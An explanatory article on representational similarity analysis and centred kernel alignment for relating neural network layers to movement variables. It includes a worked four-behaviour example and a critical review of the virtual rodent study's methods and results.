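# Representational similarity analysis for relating network layers to behaviour and movement: how it works and where it misleads

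## What does representational similarity analysis compare?

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares two descriptions of the same set of situations. The analyst checks whether situations that are close together in one description are also close together in the other, rather than matching the descriptions directly. Neuroscientists named the method in 2008 as a way to relate brain recordings to computer models. Researchers have since applied it to artificial neural networks, including ones that move a simulated animal's body. With these, they usually ask which layer of the network corresponds to which aspect of the movement (posture, speed, or joint forces).

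An artificial neural network consists of simple computing units arranged in layers. Each unit typically takes in numbers from the previous layer, adds them up with different weights, and outputs a single number, its activation. In a network that controls a body, the first layer receives simulated sensory input (joint angles, touch, perhaps a camera image), and the last layer outputs commands to the motors or muscles. At any moment, a layer with 500 units has 500 activations, and this list of numbers is the layer's activity pattern.

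RSA needs one activity pattern for each of several conditions. A condition can be a stimulus, a single moment, or a group of moments, such as every moment when the animal rears on its hind legs. For a group, the analyst averages the activations over its moments. Most of the vocabulary comes from vision research, where the conditions are usually pictures, but Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen (2019), in *Peeling the Onion of Brain Representations*, point out that the same concepts apply to motor representations.

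### The correspondence problem

Suppose the simulated body has 40 joint angles. Each condition then has a list of 500 activations and a list of 40 angles. The lists differ in length, so we cannot correlate them entry by entry. Equal length would not help much, because no unit has to correspond to a particular joint, and a unit's activation often depends on a mixture of many things. Comparing two layers poses the same problem. Even two copies of one network, trained from different random starting weights, may perform the same task but distribute the computation differently across their units.

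*Representational similarity analysis* (Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini, 2008) described this problem for neuroscience. A model's units do not correspond to the channels of a brain recording, whether single cells or voxels (the small cubes of tissue that a brain scanner measures). Nor do the channels correspond between recordings made with different techniques or taken from different people or species.

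One way around this is to fit a mapping, such as a regression that predicts each joint angle from all 500 activations. This is a good approach, but Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013) warn in *Representational geometry* that such mappings can be hard to establish and generally require a separate data set.

RSA doesn't need the mapping because it compares distances between conditions. The analyst measures how far apart the conditions are in each description, such as joint angles or the layer's activations. In joint angles, for example, walking and trotting might be close together and rearing far from both. Ten conditions make 45 pairs and so 45 distances, whether each condition is described by a list of 500 entries, 40 entries or, for speed, just one. Because both descriptions give 45 distances, the analyst can correlate the two sets, and the result is the RSA score. The table that holds a set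 of distances is called a representational dissimilarity matrix (RDM). A layer RDM is computed from a layer's activity, and a variable RDM from a measured quantity such as speed or the set of joint angles.

### Where the idea comes from

The psychologists Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman argued in 1970 that the mental representation of a square need not be square, but should be more similar to the representation of a rectangle than to that of a green flash or the taste of a persimmon. In second-order isomorphism, as they called it, the relations among things correspond to the relations among their representations, but no single representation has to resemble its object. Psychologists worked with the idea for decades, mostly using people's judgements of how similar two things are.

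The use of RSA on artificial networks grew out of a philosophical dispute. Paul Churchland held that a brain represents a thing by a position in the space of its possible activations. Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore objected that Churchland could not say when two people have the same space, since no two brains share the same neurons and wiring. In *How Can I Know What You Think?*, Laakso and Cottrell (1998) answered with a procedure that was essentially RSA, though they did not use the name. They computed the Euclidean (straight-line) distance between every pair of activity patterns in one network, did the same in the other, and correlated the two lists of distances.

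They tried it on small networks that learned to sort 627 light readings from colour samples into five colour names. Each network had three hidden units (those between input and output) and received the readings in one of four encodings. One encoding used 12 decimal numbers per sample, and another used 96 binary digits. The distances among the inputs correlated at about 0.6 between these two encodings, while the distances among the hidden-unit patterns correlated at above 0.8. The correlation was higher still, at more than 0.87, for networks that shared an encoding and differed only in their starting weights. In a second experiment, they varied the number of hidden units and again found similar representations.

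Part of that agreement arises because all the networks had to separate the same five colours, and patterns that form five tight clusters give correlated distances wherever the clusters lie. Still, the experiment showed that one can measure how similar two layers are without knowing what any unit in either of them does.

Fodor and Lepore replied that two identical geometries can carry different contents. One person might place dogs at "small" on a scale of size and "medium" on a scale of speed, while another places them at "small" on usefulness and "medium" on furriness. Dogs would have the same position in both spaces, even though the two people were thinking about different properties. *Some pitfalls of measuring representational similarity using representational similarity analysis*, whose supplement retells the dispute, extends the objection to RSA. The objection seems right. When one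 side of the comparison is a measured variable, the analyst knows what that side is about, but a good match does not show that the layer has the same content.

Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini gave the method its present name and a much wider scope. They proposed comparing RDMs to connect brain recording, behavioural measurement and computational modelling. Using brain scans of people looking at objects, they related RDMs from early visual cortex and the fusiform face area, which responds strongly to faces, to RDMs from models of widely varying complexity. Kriegeskorte and Kievit add that an RDM can also come from a description of the stimuli, similarity judgements, the confusions people make between stimuli, or reaction times. Joint angles and torques can be used without changing the method, because distances can be computed from any data that has a list of numbers for each condition.

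### What the distances keep and what they lose

The distances in the RDM completely determine how the conditions are arranged relative to one another. This arrangement is the layer's representational geometry. Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen show that if the noise is Gaussian and equally strong in every direction and for every condition, the Euclidean distances determine how well a decoder with access to all the units could tell any two conditions apart, or read off any property of the conditions.

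An RDM does not preserve the identity of the units. For example, a layer might have two units, one active only in walking and the other only in rearing. Rotating the space of activations by 45 degrees gives a layer in which one unit goes up in walking and down in rearing, while the other responds equally to both. The two layers would look quite different in recordings from single units, but the Euclidean distance between walking and rearing is the same in each, and so is the RDM. Reflecting or shifting the whole set of patterns also leaves the RDM unchanged. We therefore cannot tell from an RDM whether a few units carry a distinction strongly or many carry it weakly. This is mostly an advantage for questions about whole layers, but it makes the method unsuitable for finding a "speed unit".

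Two other losses matter more here. Averaging within a condition removes moment-to-moment variation, and the RDM covers only the conditions the analyst chose. Distances other than Euclidean discard other information. For example, the correlation distance, which is popular in neuroscience, discards a layer's overall level of activation.

### Layer against layer, and layer against variable

When an analyst compares two layers, neither is labelled with the features it represents. A high score means that both layers arrange the conditions in much the same way, but it doesn't show which features of the conditions produce that arrangement. In *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026) call comparison across systems perhaps the most powerful application of RSA, and they distinguish it from the question of which feature a system represents.

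When a layer is compared with a measured variable, the variable's RDM serves as a hypothesis about the layer. An RDM for speed, for example, contains the distances, up to a change of scale, that a layer would have if its activity varied only with speed and in proportion to it. This hypothesis needs to be tested against alternatives. In a brain-scanning study reviewed by Kriegeskorte and Kievit, Carlin and colleagues built separate RDMs for a pictured face's gaze direction, its head direction, and whether its gaze met the viewer's. They found activity in a region of the right temporal lobe that followed gaze direction across different views of the head. Because gaze and head direction usually go together, a good score for gaze would have meant little if they had not tested head direction too. The same problem arises with a moving body, whose posture, speed and force constantly change together.

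### Three meanings of "tracks"

Comparisons with a variable tend to end in a sentence like "this layer tracks speed", which can mean at least three things.

- **Speed can be recovered from the layer.** Someone who saw only the activations could work out how fast the animal was going.
- **Speed dominates the layer's geometry.** Conditions with different speeds lie far apart, and conditions with the same speed lie close together even when the postures differ.
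- **The network uses the layer's speed information to act.** Change that information, and the movement changes with it.

Pohl and colleagues distinguish four properties for classifying such claims, given a neural response r, a feature of interest s and other features n. Three of the properties use information theory. The entropy H of a quantity measures how uncertain one is about it, and the mutual information I(s;r) measures how much knowing r reduces uncertainty about s.

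A response r is *sensitive* to speed s if it carries information about speed. I(s;r)/H(s) measures the share of the uncertainty about speed that the response removes. The response is *specific* to speed if speed explains most of the response's variation, measured by I(s;r)/H(r). It is *invariant* to posture n if posture makes no difference to it at a given speed, measured by 1 − I(n;r|s)/H(r|s), where the bar means "given". All three measures run from 0 to 1.

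The fourth property, unlike the first three, is causal. A response is *functional* if later stages of processing use the information in it, which correlation alone cannot establish. The best evidence comes from interventions. In a classic experiment cited by Pohl and colleagues, Salzman and colleagues stimulated neurons that prefer a particular direction of motion and found that reports of the perceived motion shifted towards that direction.

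These conclusions depend on which features the analyst thought to include. Pohl and colleagues give the example of a participant who looks at apples and decides whether to eat them. If the red apples tend to be ripe and the green ones are not, a response to colour will look like a response to ripeness. Adding a variety that can be ripe while still green solves this, because among apples of the same colour, a response that only follows colour carries no information about ripeness.

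Recoverability corresponds to sensitivity, and use corresponds to functionality. Dominance of the geometry has no exact counterpart among the four, because information measures do not depend on distance. For example, a layer might have one unit that follows speed faintly but reliably and 499 others that respond strongly to posture. This layer can be almost perfectly sensitive to speed even though speed barely affects the distances between its activity patterns.

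An RSA score directly reflects dominance because it is high when the conditions that differ most in speed are also farthest apart in the layer. In a compatible reading of RDMs, Pohl and colleagues take large distances between categories to indicate sensitivity to the category, and small distances within a category to indicate invariance to whatever varies there. In this reading, RDMs mostly do not show specificity, because averaging has removed the variation that does not depend on the stimulus.

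If a layer's distances really follow differences in speed, its activity must carry some information about speed, or about something that varied with speed in those conditions, as colour varied with ripeness. But a low score is only weak evidence that speed can't be recovered from the layer. In a study of human colour vision that Kriegeskorte and Kievit describe, the geometry of visual area V4 matched the way people perceive colours and that of V1 did not, yet colour could be decoded most accurately from V1.

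An RSA score gives little evidence about how a network uses the information in a layer, and the problem is harder for movement than for vision. An apple's ripeness comes before the brain's response, and the decision to eat comes after it. An animal's speed comes both before and after the network's activity, because the network's commands produce it and the senses feed it back a moment later. A layer whose RDM matches speed might therefore be setting the speed, registering it, or receiving a copy of the commands without influencing them, and the score could be the same in each case. Pohl and colleagues limit their discussion to features of the environment and list motor commands among the cases still to consider.

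## How are the matrices built and compared, step by step?

An analysis of a moving body starts from a recording that holds, for every time step, the activations in each layer and the measured state of the body. Four behaviours and two units are enough to follow by hand how such a recording becomes an RSA score. Suppose a simulated rat walks, runs, rears and grooms, and the averages for each behaviour are these:

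| Condition | Speed (cm/s) | Head height (cm) | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk | 10 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Run | 40 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Rear | 0 | 18 | 0 | 1 |
| Groom | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

Does this layer arrange the four behaviours by speed or by head height?

### Choosing and averaging the conditions

Khaous and Wisniewski (2026), in *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, split the choice of conditions into two decisions: which inputs to include and how to group them. Their conditions were vowels and their networks were mostly speech models, but the same decisions arise with a recording of behaviour. For example, a researcher has to decide whether a stumble in mid-run counts as running, and whether trotting and galloping are one condition or two. These decisions can change the result considerably, but for now we take the four behaviours as given.

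The analyst averages the variable over the same moments as the activations. If the rat runs for 3,000 time steps and rears for 30, the average for rearing will usually be much noisier, and noise increases distances. One remedy is to use the same number of moments for each condition. *Maintenance of color memoranda in activity-quiescent working memory states*, a study of brain activity recorded at the scalp, sorted trials into 16 bins around a colour wheel and equalised the number of trials per bin. It repeated the whole procedure 100 times so that the result would not depend on which trials were kept.

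Summaries can use the median instead of the mean. Khaous and Wisniewski averaged the networks' activity but took medians of the acoustic measurements. They concede that they have no justification for combining the two, although each choice is justified separately.

### Computing the distances

The Euclidean distance between two activity patterns a and b is the square root of the summed squared differences, unit by unit:

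d(a, b) = √[(a₁ − b₁)² + (a₂ − b₂)² + …]

Walking is (1, 0) and rearing is (0, 1), so they are √2 ≈ 1.41 apart. Running is (4, 0), so it is √17 ≈ 4.12 from rearing. When a variable is a single number, the formula reduces to the absolute difference, so walking and running are 30 apart in speed. The example gives three RDMs.

Layer RDM:

| | Walk | Run | Rear | Groom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk | 0 | 3 | 1.41 | 1 |
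| Run | 3 | 0 | 4.12 | 4 |
| Rear | 1.41 | 4.12 | 0 | 1 |
| Groom | 1 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

Speed RDM:

| | Walk | Run | Rear | Groom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk | 0 | 30 | 10 | 10 |
| Run | 30 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Rear | 10 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Groom | 10 | 40 | 0 | 0 |

Head-height RDM:

| | Walk | Run | Rear | Groom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk | 0 | 1 | 14 | 2 |
| Run | 1 | 0 | 13 | 1 |
| Rear | 14 | 13 | 0 | 12 |
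| Groom | 2 | 1 | 12 | 0 |

The diagonal is zero because every condition is at distance 0 from itself, and the lower half of each table mirrors the upper half. For N conditions, that leaves N(N−1)/2 distances to compare, so four conditions give six. *Deep Supervised, but Not Unsupervised, Models May Explain IT Cortical Representation* (Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte, 2014) compared vision models with human brain scans using 96 pictures, which make 4,560 pairs.

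### Correlating the two lists

The RSA score in its most common form is

RSA score = ρ(d_layer, d_variable)

Here d_layer is the list of distances above the diagonal of the layer RDM, d_variable is the list from the variable RDM with the pairs in the same order, and ρ is Spearman's rank correlation. To compute ρ, the analyst replaces each distance with its rank within its own list. Equal distances share the average of the ranks they occupy. The ordinary (Pearson) correlation of the ranks is then

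ρ = Σ(rₖ − r̄)(sₖ − r̄) / √[Σ(rₖ − r̄)² × Σ(sₖ − r̄)²]

where k runs over the pairs of conditions, rₖ and sₖ are the ranks of pair k in the two lists, and r̄ is the mean rank, which is 3.5 for six pairs. The example has these ranks:

| Pair | Layer rank | Speed rank | Height rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk–run | 4 | 4 | 1.5 |
| Walk–rear | 3 | 2.5 | 6 |
| Walk–groom | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3 |
| Run–rear | 6 | 5.5 | 5 |
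| Run–groom | 5 | 5.5 | 1.5 |
| Rear–groom | 1.5 | 1 | 4 |

For speed, the products in the numerator add up to 0.25 + 0.5 + 2 + 5 + 3 + 5 = 15.75. The squared deviations add up to 17 for the layer and 16.5 for speed, so ρ = 15.75/√(17 × 16.5) ≈ 0.94. For head height, the products add up to −1 − 1.25 + 1 + 3.75 − 3 − 1 = −1.5. The squared deviations add up to 17 for both the layer and head height, so ρ = −1.5/17 ≈ −0.09.

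The layer's geometry closely matches speed but does not match head height at all, even though unit 2 is active only during rearing, the one behaviour in which the head is high. Unit 1 varies by 4 across the behaviours and unit 2 by only 1, so speed dominates the distances.

Leaving the diagonal out of the lists matters because every model correctly predicts a condition's zero distance to itself, so including those zeros raises all scores. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* (Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues, 2023) makes this point about resampled data. In the four-behaviour example, correlating the complete tables would raise the score for head height from −0.09 to 0.55. *Functional MRI Representational Similarity Analysis Reveals a Dissociation*, a study of how the visual system represents location, did correlate complete tables, using all 2,401 entries for 49 locations.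 The effect is small with that many conditions, where a true score of zero would come out at about 0.06, but it would be serious with ten behaviours.

### Why ranks, and what to do about ties

Spearman's correlation uses only the order of the distances. Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, recommend rank correlations because analysts rarely have reason to expect a linear relation between the two sets of distances. For example, a layer might respond strongly to the difference between standing and walking, but much less to an equal difference in speed between two fast runs. Its distances would then rise with differences in speed along a curve, which lowers a rank correlation less than a Pearson correlation.

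Schütt and colleagues describe stricter measures than rank correlation. Pearson correlation assumes that the two lists agree up to scale and a constant shift. Cosine similarity (the sum of products of the two lists, divided by the product of their lengths) also assumes that a predicted distance of zero means a measured distance of zero. In simulated brain data built from the layers of an image-recognition network, Schütt and colleagues found that rank correlations identified the right layer at least as well as plain Pearson and cosine, even though they assume less. Versions of Pearson and cosine that account for the noise shared by distances with a condition in common did better.

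In the example, speed has two pairs of equal distances, because speed is zero in both rearing and grooming. Ordinary Spearman correlation divides by the spread of the ranks. Ties shrink that spread, which slightly raises the score of a variable RDM with tied distances. Nili and colleagues found that this can make a simplified model score higher than the true one, and recommended Kendall's τ_a, a rank correlation that avoids the problem but is slow to compute. Schütt and colleagues now prefer ρ_a, the average of Spearman's ρ over all the ways of breaking the ties. For n distances, it has the same numerator as ρ, but its denominator is always (n³ − n)/12. With six distances the denominator is 17.5, so the layer's score for speed becomes 15.75/17.5 = 0.90, and its score for height stays at −0.09.

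### Linear CKA

Some studies compare inner products instead of distances. The inner product of two activity patterns is the sum of their products, unit by unit, and it is large when the same units are strongly active in both. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed centred kernel alignment (CKA) for comparing network layers on this basis. In its linear form it is

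CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

X is a table of activations with one row per condition and one column per unit. Y has the same rows, and its columns are the units of the other layer or, for a variable, the measured quantities. The analyst first subtracts each column's mean from that column, which is why the name includes "centred". Yᵀ is Y with rows and columns swapped. Each entry of YᵀX is the product of one column of Y and one column of X, multiplied condition by condition and summed. XᵀX does the same for pairs of columns within X, and YᵀY for pairs within Y. The double bars stand for the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

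Kornblith and colleagues show that comparing columns with this formula is equivalent to comparing conditions, as RSA does. The numerator equals the sum of products of corresponding entries in XXᵀ and YYᵀ, which contain the inner products between conditions.

In the example, centring turns unit 1 into (−0.25, 2.75, −1.25, −1.25), unit 2 into (−0.25, −0.25, 0.75, −0.25) and speed into (−2.5, 27.5, −12.5, −12.5). The products of speed with the two units sum to 107.5 and −12.5, so the numerator is 107.5² + 12.5² = 11,712.5. XᵀX has 10.75 and 0.75 on its diagonal and −1.25 off the diagonal, so its norm is about 10.92. The norm of YᵀY is 1,075. The CKA for speed is 11,712.5/(10.92 × 1,075) ≈ 0.998. For head height, the sums of products are −17.25 and 9.75, the norm of YᵀY is 128.75, and the CKA is 392.6/(10.92 × 128.75) ≈ 0.28.

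The CKA of 0.28 can't be compared directly with the rank correlation of −0.09 because they are on different scales. CKA squares the sums of products, so it runs from 0 to 1 and counts a negative relation as much as a positive one. About three quarters of the numerator for height comes from unit 1, the speed unit, which happens to be most active in a behaviour where the head is low.

CKA and RSA are nevertheless closely related. Williams (2025), in *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment*, proves that linear CKA is exactly RSA with squared Euclidean distances, an extra centring step and cosine similarity as the comparison. The centring step subtracts the row mean and column mean from each entry of the RDM, then adds back the mean of the whole table. For walking and running, the squared distance is 9, the row and column means are 3 and 10.5,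 and the overall mean is 5.75. This gives 9 − 3 − 10.5 + 5.75 = 1.25, which is −2 times the inner product of the two centred patterns, −0.625. Every entry of both tables has the same factor of −2, so it cancels in the cosine. Williams leaves out the Spearman version as hard to analyse mathematically, and no such identity links it to CKA.

The best-known application to a moving body uses CKA. In *Deep Neuroethology of a Virtual Rodent*, Merel, Aldarondo and colleagues (2019) trained networks to control a simulated rat and compared the networks' layers with its posture, movement and forces. The formula in their appendix omits the square in the numerator, which is probably a misprint, since they take the index from Kornblith and colleagues. A score computed with the formula as printed will change if speed is converted from centimetres to metres per second.

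### Variables that are not a single number

When the variable is a category, the variable RDM usually has a 0 for two conditions in the same category and a 1 for two in different ones. In *Top-down modulation of visual action perception*, a brain-scanning study in which people watched videos of actions, the researchers entered 0 when two videos showed the same kind of limb and 1 when one showed a hand and the other a foot.

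If walking and running count as "travelling" and rearing and grooming as "staying put", the category RDM has a 0 for walk–run, a 0 for rear–groom and a 1 for the other four pairs. The example layer scores 0.32 against it with ordinary Spearman and 0.26 with ρ_a. Nearly all the entries in a category RDM are tied, so the choice between the two coefficients matters more here than it did for speed. The ties also mean that a layer whose six distances all differ can score at most 0.83 with Spearman, or 0.69 with ρ_a, even if its two within-category distances are the smallest.

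Distances between angles must be measured around the circle. Gait phase is how far the animal is through its stride, from 0° to 360°, where the next stride begins. Phases of 350° and 10° are 20° apart, although subtraction gives 340°. The circular distance between angles a and b is the smaller of |a − b| and 360° − |a − b|. The colour-wheel study measured differences in hue this way. Averages within a condition must also be circular, because the ordinary mean of 350° and 10° is 180°, nearly half a stride from both.

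The analyst has to encode these variables differently for CKA, which takes columns of numbers rather than a table of distances. A phase becomes two columns, its cosine and sine, which place it on a circle. A categorical variable becomes one column per category, with a 1 for conditions in that category and a 0 for the rest.

Each feature set produces a single RDM, using the Euclidean distance over all its quantities at once. *Object-directed action representations are componentially built in parietal cortex* described 33 objects in a space of 54 kinematic dimensions, derived one table of similarities between the objects, and compared it with brain scans. This is straightforward when all the quantities share a unit, but posture data often mix joint angles in degrees with positions in millimetres or centimetres. If one joint differs by 30° between rearing and grooming and head height differs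 by 12 cm, the angle adds 900 to the squared distance and the height adds 144. With height in millimetres, it adds 14,400 instead, so the RDM mostly reflects head height even though the postures are the same.

The common way to combine quantities with different units is to divide each by its standard deviation. This gives a joint that hardly moves the same weight as one that swings through a wide arc, and it makes 38 joint angles together count for more than a single head height. Another option is to set the weights by hand. *Multimodal Representation Learning for Place Recognition Using Deep Hebbian Predictive Coding* measures the distance between two poses by adding their orientation distance, weighted by 0.3, to their position distance, weighted by 1. It reports that these weights were suitable in all its experiments.

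Merel and colleagues reduced the rat's joint angles to their 15 main directions of variation (principal components), did the same for the joint positions, and combined the two into a posture set of 30 numbers. Reducing them separately ensures that the set includes both angles and positions, but it doesn't equalise their influence on the distances, because a principal component keeps the units of the quantities it summarises. No weighting is neutral, so a posture score always depends on the weighting used.

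### From one score to a profile

To find out where in a network a variable matters most, the analyst repeats the procedure for each layer, keeping the conditions and the variable RDM fixed. Suppose the example network has a second, deeper layer with the patterns (1, 0) for walking, (1, 1) for running, (5, 0) for rearing and (2, 0) for grooming. Its six distances, in the same order as before, are 1, 4, 1, 4.12, 1.41 and 3, and the Spearman scores are:

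| | Speed | Head height |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 0.94 | −0.09 |
| Layer 2 | 0.13 | 0.81 |

Each column is a profile by depth. The geometry follows speed in layer 1 and head height in layer 2.

Comparisons down a column are safer than comparisons along a row because only the layer changes down a column. Along a row, the variable RDM changes, which also changes the number of ties and the highest achievable score, as the category example showed. In the virtual rodent study, the conditions also change along a row, because Merel and colleagues divided the recording into 50 groups of moments separately for each of their eight feature sets.

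An untrained copy of the network is often a better baseline for a profile than zero. Khaous and Wisniewski also ran their analysis on networks with random weights. These had a median score of 0.50 against the acoustic arrangement of the vowels, compared with 0.90 for trained speech and audio models. A network that receives joint angles as input would probably give a similar result, because random weights tend to preserve much of the geometry of their input. An early layer could then score well for posture before any training, and the untrained copy's profile would show this.

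## Which layers of the virtual rodent tracked which movements?

Merel and colleagues asked whether a network that controls a whole body produces movement through explicit representations of forces, kinematics, or whole behaviours such as running and jumping. They had to adapt RSA because the behaviour was continuous and had no natural units. They found that the layers nearest the motors matched fast movements better than the earlier "core" layer did. The core matched slow movements better than fast ones, and no layer matched forces strongly. In *Embodied sensorimotor control*, a review of such simulations, Almani, Lazzari and colleagues (2025) still describe the study as the exception in a field that lacks networks trained on several motor tasks.

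### The body, the tasks and the network

The simulated body runs in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Its proportions come from laboratory rats. The researchers weighed the body parts of two dissected rats and measured the limbs and trunks of seven. The body has 38 controllable degrees of freedom, or separate ways a controller can move it. The neck, spine and tail have more joints than this number suggests because simulated tendons bend several of them together.

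The body senses its own joint angles and joint speeds, the state of its tendons, the positions of its head and paws relative to the pelvis, contact at the paws, which way is up, and how the trunk is moving. A camera on the head supplies a colour image of 64 × 64 pixels. A single network learned four tasks with this equipment:

- run along a corridor at a target speed, jumping over gaps
- find all the blue orbs in a maze
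- escape from a hilly, bowl-shaped region
- touch an orb with a forepaw, then touch it again 800 milliseconds later, give or take 100 (the "two-tap" task).

The input contained no label for the task, so the network had to work out the task from the camera image.

Two small networks condense the image and the body senses. Their outputs go to the core, a recurrent layer, whose units also receive the layer's own earlier activity and so can carry information forward in time. Training adjusts the core to predict value, the reward expected from the current situation onwards. The core's output goes to the policy, which consists of one, two or three further recurrent layers and issues the motor commands. Each of these layers has 128 units.

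Two features of this design affect how we should interpret the results. The core learns whatever helps it predict reward, rather than how to produce movement, because training signals from the policy do not flow back into it. The policy receives input from the body senses directly as well as through the core, so some of its match to posture and speed may come straight from that input.

The network learned by trial and error. The bowl task was hard to learn alongside the others, so the researchers trained a separate expert on it and used that expert as a weak guide. This made training succeed more reliably from different random starting weights, and the researchers needed that reliability to compare networks with different numbers of policy layers.

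The trained virtual rats reared, jumped, ran, climbed and spun. Their movements did not exactly match those of real rats, but they galloped at 4–5 strides per second, as laboratory rats do.

### From continuous movement to 50 conditions

The researchers recorded 25 trials of every task for each network design, storing the activity of the core and policy units along with the joint angles, forces and sensory input. How to group the moments into conditions depends on the research question, since two moments may have nearly the same posture but quite different speeds.

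Merel and colleagues therefore described the movement in several ways and made a separate partition for each description. The sets that their appendix names come to eight:

| Feature set | What it describes |
|---|---|
| Joint angles | The angle of each joint at one moment |
| Joint speeds | How fast each joint angle is changing |
| Actuator forces | The forces that drive the body |
| Posture | 30 numbers summarising joint angles and joint positions |
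| Slow kinematics | Movement at 0.3–5 Hz (cycles per second), in 30 numbers |
| Intermediate kinematics | Movement at 1–25 Hz, in 30 numbers |
| Fast kinematics | Movement at 5–25 Hz, in 30 numbers |
| Behavioural features | Posture and intermediate kinematics together, in 60 numbers |

The kinematic sets build on the posture set's 30 principal components, which vary as the animal moves. A wavelet transform measures how strongly each component oscillates around a given moment at each of 25 time scales. For the 15 joint-angle components, that gives 15 × 25 = 375 numbers per moment, which the researchers reduced to 15 with another principal component analysis. They did the same for the joint positions and combined the two results into a set of 30. They repeated this procedure for three frequency ranges to produce the slow, intermediate and fast sets.

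A gallop of 4–5 strides per second falls at the upper end of the "slow" range, so a layer that tracked only the rhythm of galloping would count as matching slow kinematics. The "fast" set therefore mostly describes movements within a stride, such as the quick swing of a paw. The intermediate range overlaps with both, so a score for it does little to distinguish slow from fast.

The researchers formed the conditions using k-means clustering with 50 clusters. The algorithm places 50 centres among the data points, assigns each moment to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its moments, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing. When the features are joint angles, one cluster might contain all the moments when the animal crouches with its left forepaw forward, whatever it is doing. With slow kinematics, a cluster might contain several seconds of steady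 running.

Each cluster is one condition. After averaging, a layer becomes a table with 50 rows and 128 columns, and the posture set becomes one with 50 rows and 30 columns. Linear CKA then compares the two tables.

In brain recordings, much of the variation that averaging removes within a condition is noise, but the virtual rodent's units have no noise of their own. Randomness enters through the motor commands and reaches the network through the senses, so when two moments in a cluster have different activity patterns, the network's input or recent history also differed. Averaging discards those differences, and a layer near the motors may need some of them to control the next few milliseconds of movement.

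### The formula in the appendix

The missing square is not the only problem with the CKA formula that Merel and colleagues print. Theirs reads

‖XYᵀ‖ / (‖XXᵀ‖ × ‖YYᵀ‖)

The transposes are also in different places than in Kornblith and colleagues' formula, whose numerator is ‖YᵀX‖². This doesn't change the denominator, because XXᵀ and XᵀX have the same norm, but it does change the numerator. X can be multiplied by Yᵀ only if the two tables have the same number of columns, and a layer with 128 units and a posture set with 30 quantities do not. Two layers with 128 units each could be multiplied this way, but the product would pair unit 1 of one layer with unit 1 of the other, which is the unit-by-unit matching that RSA is supposed to make unnecessary.

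Even with the transposes corrected, the missing square would make the score depend on the scale of the data, so scores could not be compared between layers or between feature sets. In the four-behaviour example, the CKA for speed would drop from 0.998 to 0.009 with speed in centimetres per second, or to 0.92 in metres per second. Doubling all of a layer's activations would halve its score.

The sentence below the formula also points to a misprint. It equates the numerator with the sum of products of corresponding entries in XXᵀ and YYᵀ, which is true of Kornblith and colleagues' numerator but not of the printed one. The same appendix has a similar slip where it defines the behaviours that two tasks share as the intersection of the first task's set of behaviours with itself.

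### Fast movements in the policy, slow ones in the core

The policy layers matched fast kinematics better than the core did. The core matched kinematics moderately, and matched slow features better than fast ones. This difference was largely consistent across network designs, whether the policy had one layer or three.

The comparison between policy and core on fast kinematics is more secure than the comparison between slow and fast features within the core, because the core's slow and fast scores come from different partitions.

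Merel and colleagues introduce the result with "as expected", which is reasonable given how quickly the units' activity changed. Core units typically fluctuated over 1–10 seconds, and policy units over less than a second. A layer whose activity hardly changes during a stride cannot have very different patterns for different parts of that stride. The different training of the two parts is another reason to expect the result, because expected reward usually changes more slowly than the position of a paw.

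The core's match to slow features may be due at least partly to differences between tasks. Slow kinematics differed between the four tasks more than joint speeds and forces did, and the core's activity was also largely distinct in each task. Even if the core represented only which task the animal was in, its activity would differ between the slow movements typical of the maze and those typical of the corridor, so it would get a positive score for slow kinematics. Repeating the comparison within a single task would show how much of the score remains.

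A jPCA analysis in the same study produced a similar split without dividing the recording into clusters. jPCA looks for planes in a layer's activity space in which the activity pattern rotates over time. The rotations were slower in the core than in the policy. In the two-tap task, the fastest rotation in the policy corresponded to the phase of running, and the next fastest to the phase of the tapping sequence. The fastest rotation in the core coincided with the approach to a reward. During foraging, the core's rotations correlated with reaching an orb and with discovering where new orbs were. Finding rotations is unsurprising because jPCA is built to bring them out, but the method does not force them to line up with reward in the core and with running in the policy.

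Networks with three policy layers also showed a gradient within the policy. The first layer, nearest the core, matched slow features more strongly, and the last layer, next to the motor output, matched fast ones more strongly. Merel and colleagues call this "somewhat consistent" with a hierarchy in which abstract descriptions of behaviour gradually turn into detailed movement. Their caution is appropriate because they also describe the match to fast kinematics as largely conserved across the policy layers, so the layers differ only in degree. The gradient is still more interesting than the split between core and policy, because all the policy layers were trained for the same purpose and nobody assigned slow features to the first of them.

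### Why did no layer match the forces?

In the study's RSA, activity in the core and policy layers resembled the posture and behavioural features more than the forces. This may be surprising for the last policy layer, because its output moves the body.

In the news article *Can we study AI the same way we study lab rats?*, Diego Aldarondo, one of the authors, gave this result a stronger reading than the paper does: "the network represents behaviors at an abstract scale of running, jumping, spinning". According to the paper, the policy layers, even those close to the motor output, showed no strong explicit encoding of kinematics or forces. The policy matched fast kinematics better than the core did, but this doesn't mean that fast kinematics account for most of the policy's geometry. The "behavioural features" are 60 continuous numbers describing posture and movement, not categories such as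 running and jumping, so a layer could match them without grouping moments into behaviours.

The way the body's joints are controlled may also explain the weak match to forces. Bhattasali, Cui and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the virtual rodent and report in *Neural Circuit Architectural Priors for Rat Locomotion* that the original was driven by joint positions. In this kind of control, the network sets a target position, and the actuator pulls the joint towards it like a spring of fixed stiffness. The force depends on the gap between the target and the joint's current angle.

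A knee at 20° with a target of 30° receives the same force as a knee at 70° with a target of 80°, because the gap is 10° in both cases, although the commands (the target angles) are 50° apart. If the knee is at 40° and the target is again 30°, the command is the same as in the first case but the force reverses. A layer that arranged situations by command would therefore have a geometry quite unlike that of the forces and more like that of posture, because targets usually lie near the current angles. The network never has to specify a force, because the physics simulator calculates it.

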